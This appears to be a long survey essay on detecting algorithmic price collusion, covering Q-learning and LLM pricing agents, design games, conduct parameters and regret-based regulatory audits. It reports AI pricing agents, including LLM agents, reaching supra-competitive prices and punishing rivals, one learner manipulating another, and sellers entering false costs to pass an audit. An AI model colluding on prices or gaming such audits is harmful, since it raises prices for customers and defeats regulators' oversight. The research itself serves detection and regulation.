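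Tran and Yu found the over-pruning bias in their own trading simulations. When one program placed a larger order, its rival never reacted and the deviation was profitable. Programs that maximized only current profit traded even more cautiously. With low noise, the rival did react, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. These results don't contradict Dou and colleagues, because Tran and Yu's market has no information-insensitive investors, and the theory predicts no effective price trigger in such a market.

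### Selling large positions and making markets

In optimal execution, a trader has to sell a large position within a fixed time, and every sale lowers the price for later ones. If two traders are selling the same asset, each wants to sell before the other has pushed the price down. Suppose each has 100 units to sell in ten periods. Their combined costs are lowest if each sells ten units per period. With the price effects used in one of the experiments below, a standard formula for competing traders gives a schedule in which each sells about 19 units in the first period, and their costs are 5 per cent higher than if both sold evenly.

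In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of neural networks on this task. Agents that saw only the current situation stayed close to the competitive outcome, even when the researchers made the price more prominent in the input. Agents that could also use recent prices and their own earlier trades achieved lower costs more often and for longer.

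In a follow-up, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of agents with such a memory. All ten achieved lower costs than the competitive benchmark, though not as low as with equal sales in every period. They then forced one agent to begin with a larger sale, which would have benefited it if its rival had not reacted. The rival sold faster in the next few periods, and in every pair the deviating agent lost more than it had gained. There were almost no random price movements, so an agent could infer its rival's trades from the price. Dou and colleagues' results suggest that such punishment would be harder to sustain in a noisy market.

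Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, report competition without collusion among programs that quote buying and selling prices. One program captured a large part of the orders and narrowed the average gap between the two prices, but they had trained it to minimise its opponent's profit, so aggressive pricing was to be expected. They also trained each new program against an opponent whose strategy was already fixed, and no program could observe another's quotes or trades. Two profit-seeking programs therefore never had the chance to learn to collude with each other, so the study is weak evidence that they would not.

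### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of periods of prior trial and error. In 2024, Fish and co-authors let GPT-4 agents run the two firms in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it recent prices and short notes it had written to itself. Prices soon rose above the Nash level, and how far they rose depended on seemingly harmless details of the instructions' wording. The researchers concluded from the notes that concern about price wars helped keep prices up.

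Tran and Yu's 2026 experiments cast doubt on explanations taken from such notes. Most of their agents that wrote about price wars never started one, and only one of nine prompted pricing agents punished price cuts. Some responded to the currency unit instead. When the researchers multiplied all monetary amounts by ten, an economically irrelevant change, the prices set by one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 1.86 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 the monopoly price. A high price from such an agent may reflect how it responds to the size of the numbers more than a strategy towards its rival.

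Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested what happens when competing firms use different models. Four firms sold in a larger version of the same market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest models from four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model) with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

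When all four firms used the same model, the collusion index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT firms earned no more than the Nash profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. If all four firms charged 2.71, for example, each would earn about the Nash profit, so the index would be about zero even though customers paid twice the Nash price.

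Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than markets made up of only one of the models involved. Markets with Claude, which lowered its prices when rivals did, were less collusive than those single-model markets. Two GPT firms were enough to stop any market from settling. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised prices but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which charged slightly less, partly because Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. An investigator deciding which firm to suspect would therefore be wrong to assume that the price leader gained the most.

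A language model has no short list of settings to calibrate, unlike a Q-learning program, which has a learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. Its instructions alone can greatly affect its behaviour. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers tune the prompt, which, according to the title, can make collusion stable.

A researcher could instead simulate a catalogue of models and prompts and find the combination whose prices best match the real ones. Four models and four firms give 35 possible combinations, and Lee ran 11 of them with a single prompt. Adding a second prompt for each model would raise the number to 330, and the best match in the catalogue still may not be the combination the firms use.

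## Inferring from prices alone how sellers learn

Matching real prices against a catalogue of simulated language models is one version of a broader idea. A regulator could simulate sellers that learn under many settings, find the settings whose prices resemble the real ones, and judge from them whether the real sellers are colluding. Nobody has shown that this works. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It uses two sellers' prices to test whether the designers of their pricing programs were competing.

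### A game between designers

Carissimo and colleagues look for collusion in how the programs are designed rather than in the prices. Two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning program, and the programs then compete for 40,000 rounds. A designer's payoff is their program's average profit over all rounds, including the rounds when it is still learning. If each designer's choice is the most profitable reply to the other's, the designers are competing. The researchers call choosing settings together to raise both profits orchestration, and consider it explicit collusion.

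The market is simpler than that of Calvano and colleagues. Each program charges a whole-number price from 0 to 6 and sees only its rival's last price. Production costs nothing. If the lowest price is p, customers buy 6 − p units, all from the cheaper seller or half from each if the prices are equal. Two sellers who charge the joint-profit price of 3 earn 4.50 each, but either could earn 8 by cutting its price to 2. If both charge 1, each earns 2.50 and neither can gain by changing its price, so 1 is a one-shot Nash price. (So is 0, at which both earn nothing.)

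The researchers tried ten values for each setting, which makes 1,000 designs per seller and a million pairs of designs. They simulated each pair 40 times. The simulations would have taken about 4,630 days to run one after another, but parallel computing reduced this to a week. Each design was the best reply to the other in only one pair, where both designs had a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22.

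With that exploration rate, a program keeps picking its price at random in 28 per cent of rounds, however long it runs. This makes prices noisy and slightly higher. If both programs had learned to charge 1, the random prices, which average 3, would lift the average to about 1.56. Profits in this equilibrium are slightly above the competitive level. The researchers also looked for pairs of designs where no change could help one seller without hurting the other. In these pairs, one program learns fast, explores often and gives future profits a lot of weight, while the other learns slowly, explores little, gives future profits little weight and earns more.

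The equilibrium depends on how designers count profit. In an appendix, Carissimo and colleagues score only the pricing rules that the programs have learned by the end, so profit lost to exploration doesn't count. The equilibrium discount factor then rises to 0.99 and the exploration rate to 0.44. This scoring suits firms that train their programs in a simulator before using them, while the original scoring, which includes profit earned during learning, suits firms whose programs learn on live customers. A firm that trains in a simulator could switch off exploration before it starts selling, and its prices would then show no random experiments.

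### From two price series to a verdict

The test's hypothesis is that two price series come from Q-learning programs with the equilibrium settings. If neither series is noisy, the test rejects the hypothesis, because programs with those settings never stop exploring. If there is noise, the test compares the distributions of the two sellers' prices and rejects the hypothesis if they differ, because both sellers use the same design in equilibrium. If the distributions match, an average price near the bottom of the price range is consistent with the equilibrium, and the test treats a higher average as collusion between the designers.

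Carissimo and colleagues suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the comparisons. An investigator would use it to compare the two sellers' prices with each other, and each seller's prices with simulated ones from the equilibrium, from the unequal pairs of designs and from programs whose exploration fades over time. The table shows the procedure applied to five hypothetical pairs of sellers in Carissimo and colleagues' market.

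| Prices of the two sellers | Verdict on the equilibrium hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Both mostly 1, with frequent random prices | Not rejected |
| Both vary randomly around 3 | Rejected in favour of collusion between designers |
| One varies widely, the other mostly charges 2 | Rejected in favour of unequal designs |
| Both always 3 | Rejected in favour of competitive, monopoly or cyclical pricing |
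| Both always 1 | Rejected in favour of competitive, monopoly or cyclical pricing |

The last two pairs get the same result, a rejection, although one charges the monopoly price and the other a competitive price. A rejection therefore does not establish collusion. An investigator would need to know costs and demand to tell the two cases apart by price level, and would need the same knowledge for the average-price step. A price near the bottom of the range is competitive in this market because production is free and the researchers chose the range.

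The procedure also doesn't define "noisy" or "near the bottom". The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't be used to define "noisy", because it ignores the order of prices. Sellers who repeat the cycle 3, 2, 1 have the same distribution of prices as sellers who pick 3, 2 or 1 at random.

Carissimo and colleagues only outline the procedure. They do not apply it to real prices or report error rates, which they could have estimated by running it on fresh simulated markets and counting the wrong verdicts. There is reason to expect false rejections. In *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, James and Reagle (2013) simulated bidders with identical learning settings but different random draws. In one of two bidding problems, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test falsely rejected identical settings in all 999 trials for most of the settings they tried. Their bidders learned for only 50 rounds, so early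 luck mattered more than it would over 40,000. But luck can still matter after long learning, as Calvano and colleagues' identical programs showed.

### Smooth high prices without coordination

Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices may be evidence that designers have coordinated, as may clean Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. Both patterns require programs that stop exploring. They argue that a competing designer would not choose such a program, because a different design would earn more.

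The simulations do not establish this. Designers in the game could choose only a constant exploration rate, so the researchers never tested whether a designer would lose by letting exploration fade, as it does in Calvano and colleagues' programs. Fading exploration could well be more profitable, because once a program has learned which prices are profitable, further random prices mostly cost it money, unless its rival keeps changing.

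Even if fading exploration were a poor choice, two firms could make it independently, for example by copying the same textbook settings. Carissimo and colleagues needed 40 million simulated markets to find the best replies, and real designers don't know their rival's program. The researchers say their greatest limitation is not knowing which algorithms firms use.

The lock-in that Chica and colleagues describe also contradicts the inference that smooth prices show coordination, because it needs no communication between the sellers. The starting values in the programs' tables alone can determine the outcome. A smooth price may therefore show only that the programs have stopped exploring. Carissimo and colleagues could reply that the programs' designers failed to compete, but that would count a shared mistake as collusion.

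*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies a second design game and reaches a different answer. Each firm chooses a type of pretrained pricing policy and a rule for adapting it during a limited period of competition. The paper tests Q-learning, language models and UCB, a method that favours prices it has rarely tried. With equal costs, all three had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices, even though each firm chose its strategy for its own benefit. Unequal costs and shorter periods of competition each greatly reduced collusion among Q-learning programs. The two games differ in what designers can choose and in whether they pay for the initial learning, so neither establishes what real firms would do. But a price test based on one game could misclassify firms that are playing the other.

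Prices can also be stable without a learning program. A seller who always adds the same markup to a constant cost charges a constant price. Others may keep a price because changing it is expensive, and economists call this expense a menu cost. In the two-firm market from the opening section, suppose each unit costs 3 to make and both firms charge the one-shot Nash price of 6. The unit cost then falls to zero, which lowers the Nash price to 4. A firm that cuts its price to 4.50 while its rival stays at 6 gains 4.50 per period. If the firm expects the low unit cost to last ten periods, it expects to gain 45 in total, so it won't cut its price if the change costs 50. Both firms then stay at 6, which is now the joint-profit price, although each is acting only in its own interest.

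Some real sellers do keep the same price for a long time. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) studies a market in which British power stations sell frequency response, a service that keeps the electricity grid stable. Before November 2005, they had to provide it at an administered price. After that, they could set their own prices through monthly bids. Some firms experimented, some followed the leader, and others kept the same bid for many months.

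### Similar behaviour from different learning rules

Even a regulator who knew which family of learning rules the sellers used might not be able to recover the rules' settings. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players with known learning rules and tried to identify the rules with four statistical methods. All four had difficulty telling the rules apart.

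James and Reagle looked for the reason. Their simulated bidders have settings for how much they learn from what other bids would have earned and for how long they remember. In one bidding problem, a bidder with full memory who ignored what other bids would have earned was often statistically indistinguishable from one who took it fully into account. Different settings can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour, and random draws can make bidders with identical settings behave differently. These bidders faced random draws rather than other learners. Sellers who learn from each other are probably harder to identify, because one seller's luck also affects what its rival learns.

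Even knowing the sellers' exact learning and exploration rates would not show whether they are colluding, because the same rates can lead to different strategies. An investigation should therefore try to infer how sellers respond to each other, averaging over the unknown rates.

### Earlier studies of learning agents and market data

A literature search found no study that tests for collusion by using simulation-based inference to fit simulated learning sellers to real market prices. Several studies do parts of this.

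Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023), in *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, simulated advertisers who bid for advertising space using Hedge, an algorithm that gives more probability to bids that would have earned more. They adjusted the advertisers' valuations until the simulated bids matched real aggregate bids from a large shopping site. They first tested the method on artificial bids from known valuations. However, they inferred only the valuations and assumed the learning rule.

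That assumption can change the conclusions, as one of their simulations shows. When bidders used Hedge, a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, raised more revenue per advertisement shown than a first-price auction (0.0857 against 0.0691). When they used an algorithm that learns only from the bids it has made, the first-price auction raised more (0.0830 against 0.0509). In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) infer bidders' valuations without assuming a particular algorithm. They assume only that bidders learn well enough to have no regret in the long run.

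Doraszelski and colleagues fitted learning models to real sellers in the frequency-response market. They first estimated demand and costs, then modelled firms that predict rivals' bids from past ones and keep re-estimating demand. In the middle years these models predicted bids noticeably better than an equilibrium model, and later the two did about equally well. The researchers did not fit the learning models to the first phase, because the models could hardly explain the firms' varied behaviour and experiments. Their study used much more than prices, and its main question was how firms reach equilibrium.

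*Firm Learning in a Selection Market* (Lucarelli and Saltzman, 2024) estimated several learning models for health insurers in California. The models fitted better than one in which insurers know everything from the start. The paper also checked them against the costs insurers had predicted in regulatory filings, which is a stronger test than fit to prices.

In *ADAGE*, Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) at JP Morgan calibrated simulated learners to experiments with people. In the market they used, producers forecast the next price, and their forecasts determine how much they supply. Each simulated producer incurs a penalty for processing information, and a higher penalty makes its behaviour less rational. The researchers fitted the average and spread of this penalty to prices from the experiment. The mean error was 0.005, compared with 0.010 for the theoretical equilibrium and 0.013 for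 fully rational learners.

In *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Evans and Ganesh (2024) train one policy that takes each agent's processing cost as an input, so they don't have to retrain the agents for every candidate setting. This works for limits on a trained agent's reasoning, but it would not reproduce the prices of a program that is still learning, because those prices depend on the program's whole history.

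Two related studies calibrate agents that learn to set prices. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) fits 23 parameters of merchants who cannot see each other's prices. *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (2022) fits dealers to targets for market share and trade size. These targets do not show how a dealer would respond to a rival's price cut.

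### How a transfer study could work

Researchers could combine these parts into a test of whether the inference transfers from simulated to real markets. They would first need a simulator for each plausible explanation of the prices. The candidates should include:

- sellers with fixed markups or menu costs
- learners that reach the competitive price
- learners that reach high prices by mistake
- learners that punish price cuts
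- sellers who have agreed on a price

The test should vary costs, demand and the number of sellers within every explanation. Otherwise, ordinary market changes could look like strategy. Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that strategic price movements are hard to distinguish from those caused by changes in demand or remaining capacity.

Researchers can label a simulated market by how its sellers behave, whatever its price level. After some trading, they copy the market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price, and record how the others respond and whether the cut is profitable. They must decide in advance whether to test only one-period cuts or also the most profitable longer deviation, because the two tests can give different labels. The training data should contain only what a regulator would see, such as a year of daily prices starting at an unknown point in the sellers' learning process.

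Simulating simple learners seems to take a manageable amount of computing. Carissimo and colleagues needed ten seconds per run, and at that speed one processor would simulate 100,000 markets in less than 12 days. A neural network could then estimate the probability of each explanation from the prices, much as neural posterior estimation does for parameters.

The network would then need to pass recovery tests on algorithms it was not trained on. Testing it on new runs of the same Q-learning program would show only that it can identify that program. Researchers should leave whole families out of the training data, for example by training the network on Q-learning and bandit algorithms and testing it on language models. They should also include programs that were trained separately and then matched with new rivals. Eschenbaum and Meylahn use such pairs as competitive examples, because collusion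 between Q-learning programs breaks down when their partners change. Researchers should report which explanations the network confuses and whether it does better than a simple rule based on the average price.

The test also needs to return "unknown" when the real prices look unlike anything in the simulations, or when several explanations fit about equally well, which is likely when prices are constant. Researchers should report how often this happens together with the error rate, since a test can have a low error rate simply because it returns "unknown" in most cases.

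The share of simulated markets that are collusive also affects the probabilities. Suppose half of them are collusive, and the test flags 90 per cent of the collusive ones and 5 per cent of the others. About 95 per cent of the flagged markets are then collusive. If only 2 per cent of real markets are collusive, about 27 per cent of those the same test flags would be collusive.

Researchers would apply the test to real prices last, starting with markets where other evidence shows what happened, such as cartels proved from documents. The frequency-response market would be a useful hard case. Its price doubled within a year of deregulation, and competition later drove the highest bids down. If the test indicated collusion in that first year, researchers would have to ask whether the sellers were coordinating or only inexperienced.

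### Comparing sellers with one another

Tests that examine one seller's prices alone can miss coordination, as *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* argues. Suspicious prices from one seller can also mislead. If seller A charges 6, 6, 4, 4, 6, 6 over six periods, the interpretation depends on what seller B did.

| Seller B's prices | Possible explanations of A's price cut |
|---|---|
| 6, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 | A punished B's cut, or matched it to keep its customers |
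| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | A held a sale or tried out a lower price |
| 6, 6, 4, 4, 6, 6 | Costs fell for both, both use the same software, or they coordinated |

A's prices are identical in all three cases, so no analysis of A alone could distinguish them. In a transfer study, each training example should therefore be a whole market, with all sellers' prices in time order. Researchers can check whether the network uses the relation between sellers by replacing B's prices with those of a seller from another simulated market. If the network's output stays the same, it is classifying each seller separately. Researchers should also keep all sellers from one market together when splitting the data into training and test sets, because those sellers share the same shocks.

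Joint data need accurate timestamps. If two programs react to each other within minutes, a record of one price per day does not show which moved first. The data also have to cover every important seller. If two sellers both follow a third who is missing from the record, they will appear to follow each other. An unrecorded change in a shared cost can have the same effect.

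## Separating collusion from high costs

How sellers respond to a known change in their costs can help show whether they are competing or colluding. Take two firms with the same unit cost c, and let firm i sell

q_i = 1 − p_i + 0.5p_j

units, where p_j is its rival's price. If each firm maximises its own profit, both charge the one-shot Nash price, (1 + c)/1.5. If they maximise their joint profit, both charge 1 + c/2. At c = 0.2 these prices are 0.8 and 1.1, and each firm earns 0.36 at the first and 0.405 at the second.

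Suppose an investigator sees both firms charge 1.1 and sell 0.45 units each. As in the opening section's example, she cannot tell from this whether they are colluding, because 1.1 is the price that maximizes joint profit if the cost c is 0.2, but the Nash price if c is 0.65. If c is 0.5, the same price fits intermediate behaviour, in which each firm gives its rival's profit half as much weight as its own.

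### Cost changes

When unit cost rises, competing firms raise their price by two-thirds of the increase, and firms that price jointly raise theirs by half of it. The table shows how the price of 1.1 changes when unit cost rises by 0.12.

| Weight on the rival's profit | Cost implied by a price of 1.1 | Share of a cost change passed on | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (competition) | 0.65 | 2/3 | 1.180 |
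| Half | 0.50 | 3/5 | 1.172 |
| Full (joint pricing) | 0.20 | 1/2 | 1.160 |

The investigator needs to know how much the cost changed, but not its level. A new tax on each unit sold would be ideal because its size is public.

These shares depend on the straight-line demand curve. If the products were identical and total demand were 1/P², competing sellers would pass on the whole cost increase and a cartel would pass on twice as much, so the order would be reversed. The investigator therefore has to estimate the shape of the demand curve first. The firms also have to react to the cost change. A pricing program that has stopped learning and does not take cost as an input would keep charging 1.1, whatever the reason its price was high.

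### Demand changes

Changes in demand are often easier to observe than changes in cost. Suppose rising incomes increase the first number in the demand equation from 1 to 1.15. Competing firms with a constant unit cost of 0.65 then raise their price to 1.20, while firms that set prices jointly and have a constant unit cost of 0.2 raise theirs to 1.25.

This comparison works only if the investigator knows that marginal cost does not depend on output. In the original market, two firms that set prices jointly and have a constant marginal cost of 0.2 charge p = 0.2 + 2q. Competing firms charge their marginal cost plus q, so if their marginal cost rises with output as 0.2 + q, they also charge 0.2 + 2q. The two pairs of firms would then have the same prices and sales at every level of income.

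*The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* (Bresnahan, 1982) describes this problem for an industry with a single product and proposes a solution. Shifts in demand reveal how steeply the price rises with output. That slope is the sum of the slope of marginal cost and a markup that depends on market power. To separate them, the investigator also needs something that changes how sensitive customers are to price, such as the price of a substitute.

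Suppose a substitute becomes cheaper and demand changes to q_i = 1.55 − 2p_i + p_j. At a price of 1.1 each firm would still sell 0.45 units, but customers are now twice as sensitive to price, so the demand curve has rotated around the current price and quantity. The firms that price jointly cut their price to 0.875, while the competing firms with rising costs cut it only to 1.01. Under perfect competition, which is Bresnahan's benchmark, the price would not change.

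Economists usually write the model as

P + θQ · (slope of inverse demand) = marginal cost,

where inverse demand gives the price P at which customers buy a total quantity Q. The conduct parameter θ is 0 under perfect competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. The aim is to estimate θ and the cost function together.

A theorem by Lau, also from 1982, was long thought to extend Bresnahan's result to general demand curves. According to the theorem, θ cannot be identified if all the demand variables affect the price through a single index r, with one exception. Matsumura and Otani (2024) show that this is wrong in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*. One of their counterexamples is the inverse demand P = r(1 − Q) + Q, with r above 1. The price at Q = 1 is always 1, so a change in r rotates the curve around that point. A cartel would react to this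 rotation, unlike a competitive industry producing at Q = 1.

They prove that θ and marginal cost are unidentified if and only if inverse demand has the form Q^α r + s(Q), apart from one special value of α. With such a curve, the demand variables change only its slope or only its intercept. An investigator therefore needs a variable, or combination of variables, that changes both. The proof assumes that she already knows the demand curve and that there are no random disturbances.

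Perloff and Shen argued in 2012 that the linear version of the model cannot be estimated because its variables are too closely related. The simulations in *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2023) support Bresnahan when the supply estimation properly includes the demand variables and the sample is large enough.

*Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) tests whether a change in conduct explains unusual prices and sales in 1955. It keeps its assumptions about cost and demand and compares a collusive model with a competitive one. The collusive model holds for 1954 and 1956 and the competitive one for 1955, which suggests a price war. Such a change within one industry is more convincing than a high estimate of θ for a single year, because a constant error in the assumed costs would affect all three years. (Researchers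 have since run conduct tests on rental data too.)

A conduct parameter measures how far the price is above marginal cost but doesn't identify the cause. If two pricing programs got stuck at the joint-profit-maximizing price because they explored too little, they would have the same conduct parameter as a cartel.

### Inferring cost from low regret

Conduct tests also assume that firms have reached some equilibrium, but programs that are still learning may not have reached one. Nekipelov and colleagues make only the weaker assumption that a participant has low regret, meaning that it could not have earned much more by using any single fixed price or bid throughout.

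In the duopoly, consider a firm that always charges 1.1 against a rival that does the same. At another price p′ it would have sold 1.55 − p′ units, so its regret ε is at least

(p′ − c)(1.55 − p′) − 0.45(1.1 − c).

For any given p′ this is a straight line in c, so each alternative price gives one linear constraint on cost and regret.

| Alternative price | Units it would have sold | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
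| 0.90 | 0.65 | ε ≥ 0.090 − 0.2c |
| 1.00 | 0.55 | ε ≥ 0.055 − 0.1c |
| 1.20 | 0.35 | ε ≥ 0.1c − 0.075 |

The rationalizable set contains every pair of cost and regret that satisfies the constraints for all alternative prices. Its lower edge at each cost c is the regret from not making the best deviation, (0.65 − c)²/4, which is about 0.051 at c = 0.2, 0.0225 at c = 0.35 and zero at c = 0.65.

An investigator can use the set in two ways. If she assumes that the firm's regret is at most 0.01, she can infer that its cost is between 0.45 and 0.85. If she knows that its cost is 0.2, she can infer that the firm is giving up 0.051 per period, or 12.5 per cent of its profit, by not undercutting its rival. The calculation holds the rival's price fixed, so a firm that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation has regret even if its caution is justified.

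To compute the constraints, the investigator must know what the firm would have sold at other prices. Nekipelov and colleagues studied advertising auctions, whose rules determine what a different bid would have won. With data from Microsoft's auctions, they inferred that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 per cent less than a click was worth to them. Each advertiser had almost no regret on some listings but substantial regret on a large share, which the researchers take as a sign that the advertiser was still learning.

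Under weak conditions on the auction, assuming low regret instead of equilibrium makes estimates only marginally less precise. The error in the set estimated from low regret shrinks slightly more slowly than the cube root of the number of auctions grows, so reducing it tenfold takes somewhat more than a thousand times as many auctions.

Nobody knew what a click was worth to Microsoft's advertisers, so *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) tested the method on people whose values the researchers had assigned. The 120 participants, in groups of five, each bid in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. The researchers estimated each participant's value as the one that gave the lowest regret. The typical error was 23.4 per cent in one auction format, the same as with a standard equilibrium method. In a second format it was 25.5 per cent, compared with 28.9 and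 30.6 per cent for two equilibrium methods.

The method's accuracy depended on how well people bid. Participants with the highest value earned within 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have brought them, while those with the lowest value fell short by more than half. In the first format, the method's estimates were off by about 13 per cent for the highest-value group and 40 per cent for the lowest. Participants with low values bid too much, so the method overestimated their values. Similarly, a seller who charges too much for any reason will look like a seller with high costs.

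### Auditing a seller's regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proposes an audit based on this inference. A seller passes if its prices were close to the best response to market conditions for at least one cost that the regulator considers possible. The audit tests each seller separately, so a seller can pass whatever its rivals do. It also tests the prices charged rather than the program that set them, so a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if the coin picks the competitive one.

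The audit uses a stricter measure than Nekipelov and colleagues do. Best-in-hindsight regret compares a seller's profit with what one fixed price would have earned. Swap regret, also called calibrated regret, asks how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each of its prices with another wherever it used that price:

R(c) = Σ_p max_p′ (1/T) Σ_t π_t(p) [u_t(p′) − u_t(p)].

Here π_t(p) is the probability that the seller charges p in period t, u_t(p) is the profit the seller would earn by charging p in that period at cost c, and T is the number of periods.

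The difference between best-in-hindsight regret and swap regret matters when sellers know something about demand. Suppose c is 0.2 and demand alternates between strong periods, which follow the usual equation, and weak ones, in which the equation's first number is 0.55 instead of 1. The firms price jointly at 1.1 in strong periods and compete at 0.5 in weak ones. Each earns 0.405 in a strong period and 0.09 in a weak one, an average of 0.2475. The best single price, about 0.69, would have earned a firm only 0.238, so a test of best-in-hindsight regret would not detect the collusion. Swap regret assesses each of the two prices separately. Replacing 1.1 with 0.875 would have added 0.051 in every strong period, so swap regret is about 0.025. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* makes the same point with a seller who can recognise customers unwilling to pay much.

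*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that best-in-hindsight regret is inadequate even when sellers have no such information. Many common learning algorithms choose the price that has done best on average since the start. The researchers construct a market in which one seller exploits this to lead a rival using such an algorithm to charge high prices a substantial share of the time. Both sellers earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, and neither has best-in-hindsight regret in the long run.

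*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains this kind of manipulation with a simpler game. The manipulator plays one action for the first half of the game and then switches to another. The learner relies on outdated averages, so it reacts too late. The manipulator earns about 1 per round, although it could guarantee itself only 0 with a fixed strategy against an opponent who responds optimally. A learner that minimises swap regret keeps a separate record for each of its actions, so it notices the change sooner.

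If every seller's swap regret falls to zero over time, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of prices in which no seller, knowing the price it is about to charge, would gain by charging another. In the original duopoly with c = 0.2, the only such pattern is for both firms to charge 0.8. However, according to Hartline and colleagues, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that a seller can raise prices above the competitive level even against a rival with no swap regret. They reply that the audit would catch the manipulating seller.

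### Unknown costs

The regulator needs to know only a range that contains the seller's cost. The audit computes the regret for every cost in the range and uses the lowest regret. In the duopoly at a price of 1.1, the lowest regret is about 0.031 if the regulator can rule out costs above 0.3, 0.0225 if it can rule out costs above 0.35, and zero if it has to allow for costs up to 0.65.

Hartline and colleagues simulated how this can let sellers with excessive prices pass. In each of 100 runs, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 chose among 19 prices for a million periods. Both used a simple form of Q-learning without memory of past prices. In most runs they settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller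 would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.3 possible.

These programs had the correct costs, but managers could deliberately produce the same effect by entering false ones. If both firms in the duopoly enter a unit cost of 0.65 when the true cost is 0.2, two perfectly competitive programs will charge the joint-profit price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* acknowledges that the audit cannot detect this, and suggests that third-party pricing software could be required to log the costs that sellers enter.

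American antitrust law prohibits some practices outright, under per se rules, and judges others by their effects in context, under the rule of reason. Hartline and colleagues propose making passing the audit a per se requirement and using the rule of reason to decide which costs are plausible. This is sensible, but the audit still depends on the kind of cost investigation that one might have expected data-based methods to avoid.

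Observed cost changes do little to help the audit. Suppose the firms in the duopoly price jointly and their cost rises from 0.2 to 0.32, so their price rises from 1.10 to 1.16. If they were competing, these prices would imply costs of 0.65 and 0.74, a rise of 0.09 instead of 0.12. An investigator who knows the size of the rise could spot the inconsistency. But if she assumes costs of 0.635 and 0.755, which do differ by 0.12, the average regret is only about 0.00006, because small pricing errors hardly reduce profit. Comparing price changes is therefore a much more sensitive test than measuring regret.

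### How much data the audit needs

Unlike the rules of an advertising auction, a shop's sales records do not show what it would have sold at another price. The audit therefore relies on sellers who vary their prices at random and record the probabilities. In each period, the audit estimates sales at the price charged by dividing actual sales by the probability of that price, and it sets the estimates for all other prices to zero. If a seller charges 0.90 with a probability of 0.05 and sells 0.65 units when it does, the estimate for that price is 13 in those periods and zero in the others. The average is correct, at 0.65, but single estimates are extremely noisy.

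The original audit required sellers to charge every price with some minimum probability. A seller can do this by picking a price at random in a small share of periods. With ten prices from 0.75 to 1.20, a competing firm in the duopoly that picked at random in a tenth of periods would lose about 0.005 per period, or 1.4 per cent of its profit.

The 2025 version lets sellers avoid some prices, such as those ending in certain digits. For a price the seller never charges, the audit assumes sales as high as at the next lower price it does charge, or the highest possible sales if there is none. This gives the highest regret compatible with the data, which puts the burden of proof on the seller. If a competing firm with c = 0.2 only charged 0.80, the audit would assume that it could have sold just as much at 1.20 and would put its regret at 0.24, so the firm would fail despite having priced perfectly.

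Both versions come with a guarantee. With probability 1 − α, the test passes a seller whose regret is at most r and fails one whose regret is at least 2r, if the number of periods is at least

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (kp̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)².

Here k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price and π is the smallest probability with which the seller charges any price it uses. (In the 2025 version, regret means the highest regret compatible with the data.)

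In the duopoly with the same ten prices, a firm that charges 1.10 has a regret of about 0.05 if its cost is known to be 0.2. To catch this firm, the regulator could set r to 0.025. With α = 0.05 and π = 0.01, the formula then requires about 39 billion periods of data. A firm that set a new price every second would take more than 1,200 years to produce that much. If it charged all ten prices equally often, 15 years would be enough, but such random pricing would itself give the firm a regret of about 0.05 if its rival charged 0.80.

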